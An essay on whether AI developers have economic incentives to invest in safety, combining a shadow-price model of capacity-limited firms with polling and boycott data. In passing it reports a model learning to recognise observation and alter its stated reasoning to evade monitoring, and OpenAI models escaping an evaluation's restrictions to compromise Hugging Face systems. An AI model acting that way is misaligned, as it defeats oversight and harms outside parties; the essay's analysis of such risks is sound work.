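# Why AI developers may lack incentives to invest in safety when public trust does not limit their growth

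## Who pays for AI safety work and who benefits

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether through malfunction, misuse, or acting against the wishes of the people who run them. Much of the work takes place inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their investment in safety includes money, staff, computing power and time, including the delay when a company holds a product back for testing.

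Although AI developers have investors to satisfy, optimists usually expect them to pay for safety out of self-interest. They argue that a company needs public trust, meaning people's belief that it will behave responsibly, in order to grow, and that it will lose this trust if its systems cause damage. Ralston, who runs a fund that invests in start-ups selling safety tools, makes the argument in full in *How profits can drive AI safety*, writing that "safety enables trust, which is a prerequisite for progress". His examples are aviation, where decades of safety work made flying routine for some five billion passengers a year, and cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that lets other companies do business online. In Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, Martin Whittaker, chief executive of a research organisation that studies what large American companies disclose about AI,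 says that developers increasingly see the public's trust as "the key to success". In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Kahn (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying, "Businesses value trust and reliability."

The argument assumes that a lack of trust limits the company's growth. If a developer instead lacks the computing power to serve its existing customers, winning over another million sceptics would bring in little extra profit, and the value to the firm of a little more trust (its shadow price) might be close to zero. The firm may still do a good deal of safety work, but it would need another reason to do so. Trust, use and safety are also less closely linked than the argument suggests, since people use products from companies they distrust, and they trust some products that turn out to be dangerous.

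Ralston acknowledges that the profit motive alone probably won't address the most serious dangers, such as systems that pursue the wrong goals or governments that use AI for permanent surveillance, and that these call for public money and international cooperation. Whether profit can motivate safety work therefore depends largely on the type of work and who benefits from it.

### Four kinds of safety investment

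Some safety work improves the product in ways customers notice. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's Americas operation, told Kahn that many customers prefer the company's model, Claude, because they trust it to follow instructions and rarely make things up. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes a more recent example from OpenAI's own testing. On an internal benchmark in which models operate a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol produced misaligned outcomes 18.8% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 3.4%. A business that gives a model access to its files has good reason to pay for that difference. The customer benefits from this kind of reliability, and the developer recovers its cost through the price.

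*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the basic version, the agencies bear the damage from such accidents and the developer doesn't. The developer decides how much to spend on safety before it bargains with each agency over the fee. A safer AI model makes the agencies more profitable, but the developer receives only part of that gain through the fee, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry's joint profit or for economic welfare as a whole. Because the agencies compete, they generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The result is theoretical and covers lower-impact errors, not catastrophes, but it suggests that a developer may have too little incentive to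 invest in safety even when its customers profit from a safer AI model.

Developers also have less reason to build safer models when buyers cannot tell them from less safe ones, because those buyers have no reason to pay extra for safety. This is an information asymmetry, in which the seller knows more about the product's safety than the buyer does. Customers find out within a week whether a model writes working code, but most will never learn how it would respond to a determined terrorist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that public information about frontier systems rarely reveals the precise conditions of a safety test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Insurers and investors therefore have much the same difficulty judging a model's safety as users do.

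The second kind of safety work protects against misuse, and it benefits many people besides the customers. According to Kahn, Anthropic keeps certain material, such as scientific papers on dangerous viruses, out of the data Claude learns from. It runs additional models, called classifiers, that screen what users type and what Claude answers. It also employs "red-teamers", who attack the system to find its weak points, and a group that investigates suspicious users. This group caught Chinese hackers using Claude to break into infrastructure networks in Vietnam, and North Korean fraudsters using it to get IT jobs at American companies.

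The developer pays for all this, including the salaries and the computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that filters need extra computing power, which a developer short of chips must take from something else. Measures against misuse can also burden legitimate users by obstructing useful safety research. The Vietnamese network operators and the American employers are among those who benefit, even if they have never bought anything from Anthropic. Economists call such an effect an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller and that the price leaves out. The same report gives the example of a system that enables people to make sexual images of someone without consent, where the victim suffers harm that appears nowhere in the developer's accounts. A firm that counts only its own revenue and losses will spend too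 little on preventing such harm.

Safety work that benefits customers can overlap with work that protects everyone else. A safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to make a bioweapon may also stop it from leaking a client's secrets, and business customers care a great deal about confidentiality. Developers may therefore provide some protection for the public as a by-product of serving their customers.

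Research on keeping capable systems under control is further from the market. It aims to check whether a system that acts on its own is doing what its operators intend, and to stop it when it isn't. One method is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. GPT-6 Astra did well on OpenAI's computer-use benchmark, but its written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when OpenAI tested its ability to evade oversight. Tom's Hardware reports that it began to recognise when it was under observation and changed its explanations accordingly, although OpenAI says it still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Buyers would notice the benchmark improvement in their daily work. They would find it hard to notice that the model had become harder to monitor, though this matters more if the system ever acts against its operators. That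 is a realistic concern, because in July 2026 OpenAI models got round the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A developer that publishes safety research uses its own scarce researchers and computing power, but if the research succeeds, almost everyone benefits, including rivals. Published safety research is therefore close to what economists call a public good, something that one person's use does not diminish and that is hard to exclude anyone from using. This tempts each developer to free-ride by waiting for others to do the work. A company can instead keep a method secret and use it only on its own models. It then keeps any commercial advantage, but the method does not improve anyone else's systems.

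The fourth kind is delay for testing, which may not appear in a safety budget. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic held back its chatbot in 2022 for more safety testing, and about three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Globes' *האזהרות מפני ה־AI מציפות את השאלה*, a report from the Israeli business press, explains why waiting is so expensive for AI developers. They commit to spending on computing, infrastructure and staff long before a product earns anything. Postponing a launch delays income but doesn't necessarily stop the bills, and it may make the company's valuation harder to justify to the next round of investors. Meanwhile, a competitor can release a better model, sign contracts and hire researchers.

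Testing an AI system before launch benefits the people whom the untested system would have harmed. It also benefits less careful rivals, who win customers by launching sooner. If every developer waited to test, none would lose customers to the others, and all might prefer that outcome. But each does better by launching while the rest wait, which makes this a collective action problem.

Companies do sometimes pause training anyway. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said in Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and that people want to know that AI companies develop the technology safely. Her second point repeats the trust argument, but this time the company had also made a real sacrifice. The same report quotes analysts and former government evaluators who think the developers are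 seeking public favour and want to shape the rules before they sell shares on the stock market. If so, public opinion does matter to these firms, though perhaps more through politics and investors than through customers.

### The three incentives

Doubts about whether AI companies have enough reason to invest in safety predate ChatGPT. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave an early and influential account of them in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The paper starts with ordinary industries, where the market, liability law and regulation are the three main incentives for firms to make their products safe.

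The market rewards safety when the company knows how safe its product is, buyers know it too (before they buy, or by watching what goes wrong afterwards), and buyers prefer safer products and act on that preference. Unsafe products then sell for less and damage the company's reputation. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives the example of a car without functioning brakes, which people wouldn't pay much for. Liability law makes a company compensate the people its product injures, which gives it a reason to prevent injuries that buyers did not foresee. Regulation sets requirements in advance and punishes firms that ignore them. Market incentives would be enough if markets worked perfectly and everyone had perfect information, but neither is true, so liability law and regulation exist as well. Public trust affects these incentives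 mainly through the market, as reputation, and to some extent through regulation, since a firm that releases unsafe products may bring burdensome rules on itself and its industry.

Askell and colleagues then argued that each incentive may be weak for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model any more than airline passengers can inspect aviation software, and even specialists struggle to explain why a neural network produces a given output. Waiting to learn from failures is a poor plan for buyers when a failure might be irreversible. Many of the people at risk also aren't buyers. For example, when a court buys a biased tool to predict who will reoffend, the bias harms defendants.

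Liability works poorly when many people are each harmed slightly. If AI-generated text slowly erodes people's confidence in what they read online, it is hard to say which company owes what to whom. A disaster might also cost more than the company and its insurers could pay, and future generations cannot sue. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, or they may be too strict or too lenient. AI companies can also move to another country fairly easily, and the technology may change faster than the rules. Developers may not know the risks themselves, and a company that is overconfident about its system will underinvest in safety even if every incentive works as it should.

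The paper also makes a more speculative argument. Some researchers expect AI progress to come in a sudden leap that puts one company years ahead of everyone else. That company would hardly need its customers' approval, and courts might not be able to enforce a judgment against it. Askell and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, and the rest of their case does not depend on it.

Competition further weakens the incentive to invest in safety. Responsible development takes money and time, and delay hurts a company more when the first to market gains a lasting advantage. The paper acknowledges that being first may not bring such an advantage in AI. Later companies can learn from the first one's research and mistakes, and some economists think that latecomers often do better. Askell and colleagues therefore call their paper an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings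 at least a moderate advantage.

In a talk, *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, Askell asked why, if competition leads companies to cut corners on safety, we don't see this in every industry. Drug companies, for example, also profit from being early. The paper's most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers already make firms in established industries bear much of the cost of their failures, so firms compete above an acceptable minimum of safety. This narrows the claim that competition endangers safety to industries where pressure from regulators, courts and customers is weak, and the dispute about AI is largely about how weak that pressure is.

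Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't find this plausible, since people who work at AI companies care about how their products affect others. They chose the assumption as a worst case. They argue that other motives will generally push towards responsible development and rarely against it, so if profit alone gave companies enough reason to invest in safety, real companies should do at least as well. They also warn that treating companies as profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. But they seem a little too confident about the other motives. Amodei told TIME that finding out AI's real dangers requires building and studying powerful systems. This reason for staying near the front of the race sounds sincere and has nothing to do with profit, yet it could push a company towards speed as well as towards care.

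The framework behind this argument should not be read as a description of the industry in 2026, because Askell and colleagues wrote when there was little regulation aimed at AI. Since then, the European Union's AI Act has come into force, South Korea has passed a framework law, and California has begun requiring transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is too early to tell in detail how these rules have affected actual risks, and that liability law remains uncertain. American federal policy has moved the other way. The Trump administration cancelled a requirement that developers share safety test results with the government, and in September 2026 leading companies signed a 308-word voluntary agreement on safety protocols and internal monitoring. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said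 of the agreement, "This is no substitute for hard law" (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026).

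## How the limit on a firm's growth sets the value of safety

A small model of a single firm shows how extra trust can be worth nothing to a developer that is short of computing power. Suppose the firm sells q units of its service in a year and earns a margin of m on each, meaning the price minus the cost of supplying that unit. It spends s on safety and expects to lose a further L(s) to accidents. L(s) includes only the losses that the firm itself would bear, such as repairs, lawsuits and interrupted service, and it falls as s rises. The firm chooses q and s to maximise its profit:

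profit = m·q − s − L(s)

The firm has only enough computing capacity to supply K units, so its sales, q, are limited to q ≤ K. It also can't sell more than people want to buy, so q ≤ D(s), where D(s) is demand when the firm spends s on safety. Demand rises with s if the optimists are right that safety spending earns trust and trust brings in customers.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price on each limit. Call the price of capacity κ and the price of demand μ. Then μ is the shadow price of demand, the extra profit the firm would make if people wanted one more unit. The firm maximises its profit plus the value of any unused room under the two limits:

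m·q − s − L(s) + κ·(K − q) + μ·(D(s) − q)

At the best choice, a small change in q or s makes no difference to this total. Selling one more unit earns m but uses up one unit of capacity and one of demand, so m = κ + μ. Spending one more dollar on safety creates D′(s) extra units of demand, each worth μ, and it changes accident losses by L′(s), which is a negative number because losses fall. The firm keeps spending until the last dollar brings back exactly a dollar:

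μ·D′(s) − L′(s) = 1

The first term is the return from trust, and the second is what the firm saves on its own accidents. If even the first dollar spent on safety returns less than a dollar, the firm spends nothing on it.

Whether the trust term matters depends on which limit holds the firm back. Economists call a limit binding when the firm is up against it and slack when there is room to spare. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives a rule known as complementary slackness: at the best choice, a limit's shadow price (the marginal value of loosening it) multiplied by the unused room under it is zero. A slack limit therefore has a shadow price of zero.

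If demand exceeds capacity, the firm sells K units and turns the remaining customers away. Demand does not limit sales, so μ is zero and the condition reduces to −L′(s) = 1. The firm then spends on safety only to lower its own accident losses. If demand is below capacity, some of the firm's computers stand idle, so κ is zero and μ equals the full margin m, which makes trust valuable. In an intermediate case, the firm spends just enough on safety to bring demand up to capacity.

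The mathematics comes from a general theory of how to make the best use of limited resources, which Kuhn and Tucker presented in *Nonlinear Programming* (1951). William Karush had proved the same result in a 1939 master's thesis at the University of Chicago (Cottle, 2012). Kuhn and Tucker imagined a producer turning raw inputs into something people want. They interpreted the slack in each constraint as an "unused balance" of an input, and the multipliers as prices. A leftover input has a price of zero, since more of it would only add to the leftovers. For a developer that can't serve everyone who wants its product, willing customers are the leftover input.

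### A worked example

Suppose the firm can supply 100 units and earns a margin of 2 on each. A safety programme costs 5 and raises demand by 10 units. This example leaves out accident losses for now.

If demand starts at 130, the programme raises it to 140, but the firm still sells 100 units. Its queue of customers grows and its profit falls by 5. If demand starts at 90, the programme raises it by the same amount, to 100, and the firm can meet the extra demand. It sells 10 more units, earns an extra 20 and keeps 15 after paying for the programme.

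The firm with 130 willing customers loses even more if the programme uses 3 units of its capacity, for example to run filters. It can then sell only 97 units and loses a further 6, which brings the total loss to 11.

| Demand before and after | Change in profit | Change in profit if the programme uses 3 units of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 90 | +15 | +15 |
| 90 to 100 | +15 | +9 |
| 95 to 105 | +5 | −1 |
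| 130 to 140 | −5 | −11 |

When demand is only 80, the firm has idle computers and can run the filters on them for free. When demand is 130, the filters displace paying customers. In general, if each dollar of safety spending uses c units of capacity, the right-hand side of the condition rises from 1 to 1 + κ·c. With κ = 2 and c = 0.6, each dollar spent on safety has to save the firm $2.20 in accident losses to be worthwhile. A shortage of computing power therefore discourages safety spending both because additional trust is worth nothing to the firm and because safety work costs more.

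### How to tell which limit binds

Economists have used the same reasoning to ask why some countries grow slowly. Rodrik sums it up in *Diagnostics Before Prescription* as "not all constraints bind equally". Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) objected in *Growth Diagnostics* to the long lists of reforms that advisers were giving poor countries. Governments have limited political capital, so the paper recommends using it on the constraints with the largest multipliers, where a small improvement does the most good.

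Nobody can observe a multiplier directly, so Hausmann and colleagues look for indirect signs of it. If a country needs more of something, people should be paying a high price for it, and growth should pick up when more of it arrives. They conclude that El Salvador had enough savings in the 1990s, even though it saved little, and that investment was low because the country was short of profitable things to invest in. Its lending rates were the lowest of the 16 Latin American countries compared, and its banks had more money than local borrowers wanted. When Salvadorans working abroad sent home much more money, total investment hardly changed.

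Polls may show that people distrust AI companies, but that distrust may not limit the companies' growth, just as low savings didn't limit investment in El Salvador. Better evidence would be what the companies pay a high price for, and whether their sales change when trust rises or falls. The multipliers in growth diagnostics measure a country's welfare rather than a firm's profit, but the same inference applies.

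### Why a firm with more customers than it can serve might still invest

The simple model's result depends heavily on its assumption of a fixed price. A firm with a queue of customers can usually charge more. Suppose that each price rise of 0.10 reduces demand by 10 units. With demand at 130, the firm can raise its price by 0.30 and still sell all 100 units, which gives it a margin of 2.30. With demand at 140, it can raise its price by 0.40. Its earnings rise from 230 to 240, so the programme leaves a profit of 5 after its cost, as long as the programme doesn't also use scarce capacity.

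Brazil shows this effect in a whole country. Hausmann and colleagues argue that it had plenty of good investments but too little money to finance them. Better business conditions would have increased the demand for funds, but with supply limited, this would mostly have raised interest rates. A developer with scarce computing power is like Brazil's lenders, because it can charge more when demand rises.

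However, the firm gains only if the programme wins over sceptics who would pay 0.30 more than today's price. The firm might also keep its price low, perhaps to gain market share or because it has sold fixed-price subscriptions. So the zero shadow price is an extreme case, most realistic for trust among people who would be marginal customers at best.

Safety can also raise the price a firm charges without winning over the wider public. In Tsoy's model, for example, business customers pay a higher fee for a safer AI. The model doesn't include a limit on computing power, but a firm at full capacity could benefit in the same way. If the firm sells 100 units, a safety programme costing 5 increases profit when it raises the margin on each unit by more than 0.05.

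A patient firm also considers next year. Suppose its capacity doubles to 200, and demand will be 150 without the safety programme and 160 with it. The programme costs 5 now and earns 20 later. If the firm is unsure whether the new capacity will arrive, it should still invest if it thinks the chance is above one in four, though this threshold is somewhat higher if it prefers money now to money later. Investing early only makes sense if trust takes time to build and then lasts. If the firm can win trust quickly, it does better to wait until it is short of customers.

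A slack constraint can become binding suddenly, and by then it may be hard to fix. The Dominican Republic is an example. Hausmann and colleagues describe how tourism, export factories and money sent home from abroad drove a decade of fast growth there despite weak institutions. The shadow price of good bank supervision rose as the economy grew, but the banks were influential enough to block new rules. When tourism collapsed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a Ponzi scheme in the banking system came to light. The rescue added bank losses of more than 20% of GDP to the public debt.

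Some people think this kind of shift is already happening in AI. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that companies have seen much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security since the Hugging Face incident. It attributes this largely to the companies' own awareness of risk. If that is right, the change may have come through L(s) rather than trust. A company that learns its accidents could cost more than it thought will spend more on safety even when it has more customers than it can serve.

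A large loss of trust can still hurt the firm when the shadow price is zero. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that a small multiplier guarantees that loosening a constraint will bring little benefit, but not that tightening it will do little harm. If a scandal cuts demand from 130 to 80, the firm sells 20 fewer units and loses 40. A programme that costs 5 and removes a one-in-five chance of such a scandal saves 8 on average, so it is worth having. But a scandal that only cuts demand to 105 costs the firm nothing, because it still has more customers than it can serve. The firm therefore has a reason to prevent disasters that would ruin its reputation, but little reason to prevent smaller ones.

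Finally, accidents cost the firm money whether or not the public trusts it. Suppose an accident would cost the firm 1,000, and the programme also reduces the chance of one from 3% to 2%. That saves 10 on average, so even the firm with 130 willing customers gains 5 overall. If the programme uses 3 units of capacity, however, it costs 11 in total and the firm no longer wants it.

Tsoy assumes that the number of accidents grows in proportion to how much customers use the AI. Growth then strengthens the incentive to invest in safety, because the same improvement prevents more accidents. In his model, the level of safety that business customers want rises with the size of the market. This seems to me the most serious objection to the pessimistic argument, although it depends on how much of the damage the firm has to pay for.

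### Being trusted and being safe

Demand depends on what people believe about a company, which may differ from how safe its systems are. Even a firm that badly needs trust might therefore find a cheaper way to get it than investing in safety. The firm in the earlier example has capacity for 100 units and demand for 90. If a publicity campaign costing 2 raised demand by 10, as the safety programme does for 5, the firm would gain 18 from the campaign instead of 15 from the programme. It would therefore choose the campaign, and adding the safety programme as well would lose it 5 because its capacity would already be full.

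Unlike the campaign, the safety programme can prevent accidents. If it saves the firm more than 3 in accident losses, it is the better investment despite its higher price. It may also be the better investment if publicity wears off quickly, or in the rare cases where customers can check the firm's claims.

Some valuable safety work has no effect on trust because nobody outside the company notices it. D′(s) is then zero, and the trust term in the condition disappears however much the firm needs customers. Careful testing might even reduce trust for a while if the company publishes the faults it finds. Trust motivates safety spending only if a lack of trust limits the firm's growth and people notice and reward the spending.

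### Whose trust could hold a developer back

A developer needs customers, staff, investors and political permission, and distrust could limit its access to any of them. Each limit has its own shadow price, so a developer with far more customers than it can serve might still gain from being trusted by staff, investors or politicians.

Skilled researchers are scarce, and some may refuse to work for a company they consider reckless. *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, a newsletter essay by mhdempsey, describes labour as the last constraint, but it also claims that researchers are leaving the largest companies because they can't get enough computing power for their own projects. If so, a company may keep more of its staff by giving them computing power than by earning their trust, and a safety programme that uses up that power could drive some away.

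Investors pay for the capacity that the simple model takes as given. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. It also points out that consumer trust in AI is low on average and that many businesses are struggling to adopt it, so the returns on the industry's huge investments are uncertain. If the revenue doesn't arrive, companies may cut their investment sharply. Distrust could therefore limit even a developer that currently has a queue of customers, because investors who expect weak demand later will finance less capacity now. But investors in this case care about trust only because it affects revenue, and they may think a delay for safety testing threatens that revenue.

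Political permission depends on people who may never buy the product. A government can stop a release or refuse to allow a new data centre, no matter how many customers are waiting. If it limited the firm in the example to 60 units, the firm would lose 80 in profit. A safety programme costing 5 would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a limit by more than about 6 percentage points. However, lobbying might reduce the chance by as much for less money.

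## Whether distrust limits the growth of AI companies

Several organisations that study public opinion claim that AI companies need trust to grow. One is Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust in institutions around the world. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that Edelman measured a 3-point fall in trust in technology companies going into 2026, and that its researchers say trust drives adoption while distrust is a barrier to development. Edelman (2025) found that people in the United States were more than twice as likely to reject the growing use of AI as to embrace it.

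Just Capital surveyed 1,000 American adults online in August 2026. The sample wasn't random, so the percentages are rough. Of the respondents, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, and 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. A developer might therefore earn trust by spending more time on testing. But people who use AI every day were the most likely to say so, at 72%. Because they are already customers, their extra trust can't add to the number of users, though it might lead them to use AI for more things.

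Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote on August 16, 2026 that the public's negative view of AI is a big problem and "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He traces the distrust to decades of suspicion towards companies, governments and the technology industry. He doubts a marketing campaign would help, and thinks AI companies must deliver the benefits they promised, such as curing cancer. If he is right, the need for trust may give a developer more reason to build capable models quickly than to test them for longer.

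### Use has grown without more trust

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults between February 17 and 23, 2026. Asked how much confidence they had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 59% answered "not too much" or "none", the same share as in August 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% over the same period. Pew asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever use one. Someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up could have said yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the new wording probably doesn't explain the rise.

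Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, also found that AI use grew while trust stayed low. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about the same share as in April 2025. Meanwhile, the share who had used AI to research something they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

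Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that 27% of respondents trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. This was down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%.

These polls measure different kinds of trust. Someone can doubt a chatbot's answers without thinking its developer is reckless. Pew's question comes closest to the kind of trust that is supposed to motivate safety work, although it covers companies that use AI as well as those that develop it.

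AI use grew quickly while trust stayed flat, so distrust can't have been the main thing holding people back. Something else must have driven most of the growth, perhaps better products or pressure at work. For example, Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Yet adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT.

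However, people who trust AI use it more. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by NORC, an American survey research organisation, uses a November 2025 poll of 1,090 adults. Of those who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% had at least some trust in the information it provides, compared with 20% of those who never used it. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports a similar gap in Britain, where 34% of daily users and 76% of non-users had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies.

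Trust may lead people to use AI, but using AI may also increase their trust in it. Education could partly explain both, since NORC found that graduates use AI more and trust it more. Surveys like these can't show how much more people would use AI if they trusted it more. In Pew's surveys, chatbot use rose by 16 points while confidence did not rise, but use might have risen by 20 points if confidence had risen too. To find out, a researcher would have to change people's trust without changing the product.

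### Why some people don't use chatbots

Pew also asked the 2,502 people in its sample who don't use chatbots why they don't, and they could give more than one reason. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about how their personal information would be used for 54%, and doubts about accuracy for 45%. Distrust therefore seems to keep many people from using chatbots, at least by their own account.

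The value of a small increase in trust depends on the people who are close to becoming users. In Pew Research Center's data, only a fifth of non-users, or about a tenth of all adults, said they were at least somewhat likely to try a chatbot within a year, while 40% of non-users said they were not at all likely to. A more trusted company could win over many of the persuadable fifth if they are mainly worried about privacy, but not if they are mainly uninterested, and Pew's overall percentages don't show which is true. Roughly three-quarters of adults aged 65 and over never use chatbots, and many of them might remain uninterested even if they trusted the companies completely.

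Even if non-users' distrust costs AI companies money, it gives the companies a reason to invest only in certain kinds of safety. A developer could address non-users' worries by protecting personal data and making fewer mistakes. Research on controlling systems that act on their own would do little to reassure them. The wider public does worry about such systems, though. Among supporters of a pause in Just Capital's survey, 20% named safety, loss of control or harm as the concern they most wanted addressed, almost as many as named privacy and security.

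Distrust may also limit what people let AI do. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% had used AI for research, but only 20% for medical advice and 15% for personal advice. When asked to imagine an AI tool that was proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 81% still wanted both the tool and a human involved. This might reduce AI companies' revenue without reducing their number of users, because a hospital that still has to pay a radiologist will probably pay less for the AI.

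### Revenue and computing power

ChatGPT grew from fewer than 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million later that year, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on competition in AI markets, reports 900 million weekly users in February 2026. It also reports that OpenAI has 50 million paying subscribers and $25 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). None of these figures comes from audited accounts.

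Only about one in eighteen of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for it. If a sceptic is won over but uses the free version, OpenAI earns no subscription fee and has to supply the computing power. Winning over a typical sceptic is therefore worth much less to OpenAI than its average revenue per subscriber, unless free users often become paying ones.

The clearest sign that computing power limited growth comes from Anthropic. In May 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported in *'It surprised us'* that, according to Amodei, the company's revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a pace that would multiply them by 80 in a year. Anthropic had planned its capacity for growth of 10 times a year. If growth compounds, sales roughly tripled in three months, when the company had expected them to rise by a factor of 1.8. A company in this position is more likely to lack computing power than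 customers.

Amodei's figures come from Anthropic itself, and outgrowing a plan doesn't prove that the company turned customers away, since it might have rented more capacity or raised its prices instead. Other developers may also have been in a different position. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), by the app-analytics firm Apptopia, estimated that ChatGPT's mobile app lost American daily users for four months in a row up to February 2026. A company that is losing users to its rivals has more reason to care what users think of it.

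### When companies lost trust

On February 28, 2026, OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of War, which Anthropic had refused to work with. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to abandon ChatGPT. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), some of those leaving also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group that supports President Trump.

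Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from Sensor Tower, another app-tracking firm. Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often that Saturday as on the day before. Daily users in the country fell by 13% on Saturday and a further 5% on Sunday. Yet their number was only 2% lower than in the previous week, so much of the drop may have been the usual weekend lull. American visits to the website fell more, by 17% from the previous week. Worldwide, the app's daily users rose by 3% on the Monday.

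FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported QuitGPT's claim that more than 2.5 million people had taken part in the boycott. This count included people who had only shared news of it. 2.5 million is less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. If every participant had been a paying subscriber who cancelled, OpenAI would have lost about 5% of its subscribers, a serious loss, but the actual number of cancellations must be much lower.

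Claude's share of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March, according to Apptopia, while ChatGPT's fell from 42% to 38.7%. However, ChatGPT's share had already been falling by an average of 2.5 points a month since the previous August, when it was 57%, so the March fall of 3.3 points was only slightly faster. Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, was not the target of the campaign but lost a larger proportion of its share, which fell from 15.3% to 13.5%.

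Something besides the boycott was probably helping Claude. Apptopia credited Claude's earlier rise largely to a better product and advertising. Similarweb, which measures internet traffic, also warned that factors beyond the defence dispute may have contributed to the surge in downloads, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*.

The number of people using chatbots still grew by 5% in March. If the boycott had any effect, it seems to have moved people between companies rather than put them off AI. Switching is easy because many people already use several chatbots. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey with a tech-savvy sample, found that active users used an average of 2.8. A developer may therefore gain from being trusted more than its rivals, even if distrust of the whole industry does not slow its growth.

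Anthropic did make money from the episode. Lee reports that Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% on February 27 and by 25% the next day. The company was growing faster than it had planned, but it could still serve at least some of the new customers. This is evidence against a shadow price of exactly zero. But if these customers were rewarding the company's conduct at all, they were rewarding a refusal to work with the military, not spending on testing or safeguards.

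Most Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025 were still subscribers six months later, according to YipitData, which studies purchases through emailed receipts. The share was 80.4% among those who had paid only for ChatGPT and 72.5% among those who had also paid for Claude. The receipts may miss some cancellations, so the true figures could be lower. People with a paid alternative were more likely to leave, but they may have preferred Claude for reasons unrelated to trust.

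The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own models carried out, is a better test of how customers react to a safety failure. On August 13, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, up from $25 billion in February (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion*). On September 29, Axios cited unnamed sources who put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). That would be a rise of about three-quarters in under seven weeks, which is so fast that the two figures may measure different things.

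If these reports are even roughly right, customers didn't leave OpenAI in large numbers. But OpenAI also began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Revenue might have grown faster without the attack, or the attack might have put off cautious businesses while the new model attracted others. Annual contracts could also delay any loss of revenue, since a customer who loses confidence in August may not be able to leave until the following year.

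### Business buyers, data centres and legislators

Business buyers have more to lose from a faulty system than the average chatbot user, and they may have to build their own controls before they can use one. Those controls add to the cost of the system, so businesses may buy less. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) finds that companies increasingly recognise the importance of investing in responsible AI. However, McKinsey is a consultancy with an interest in that conclusion, and a company can take the issue seriously without delaying a purchase. *The Inference Bottleneck* reports that OpenAI has more than 9 million paying business customers, so any caution among them hasn't prevented widespread adoption.

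Opposition to data centres might be a more serious problem, because it could worsen the shortage of computing power. In Quinnipiac's poll, 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported it. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 60% wanted data centre construction slowed down and 15% wanted it sped up.

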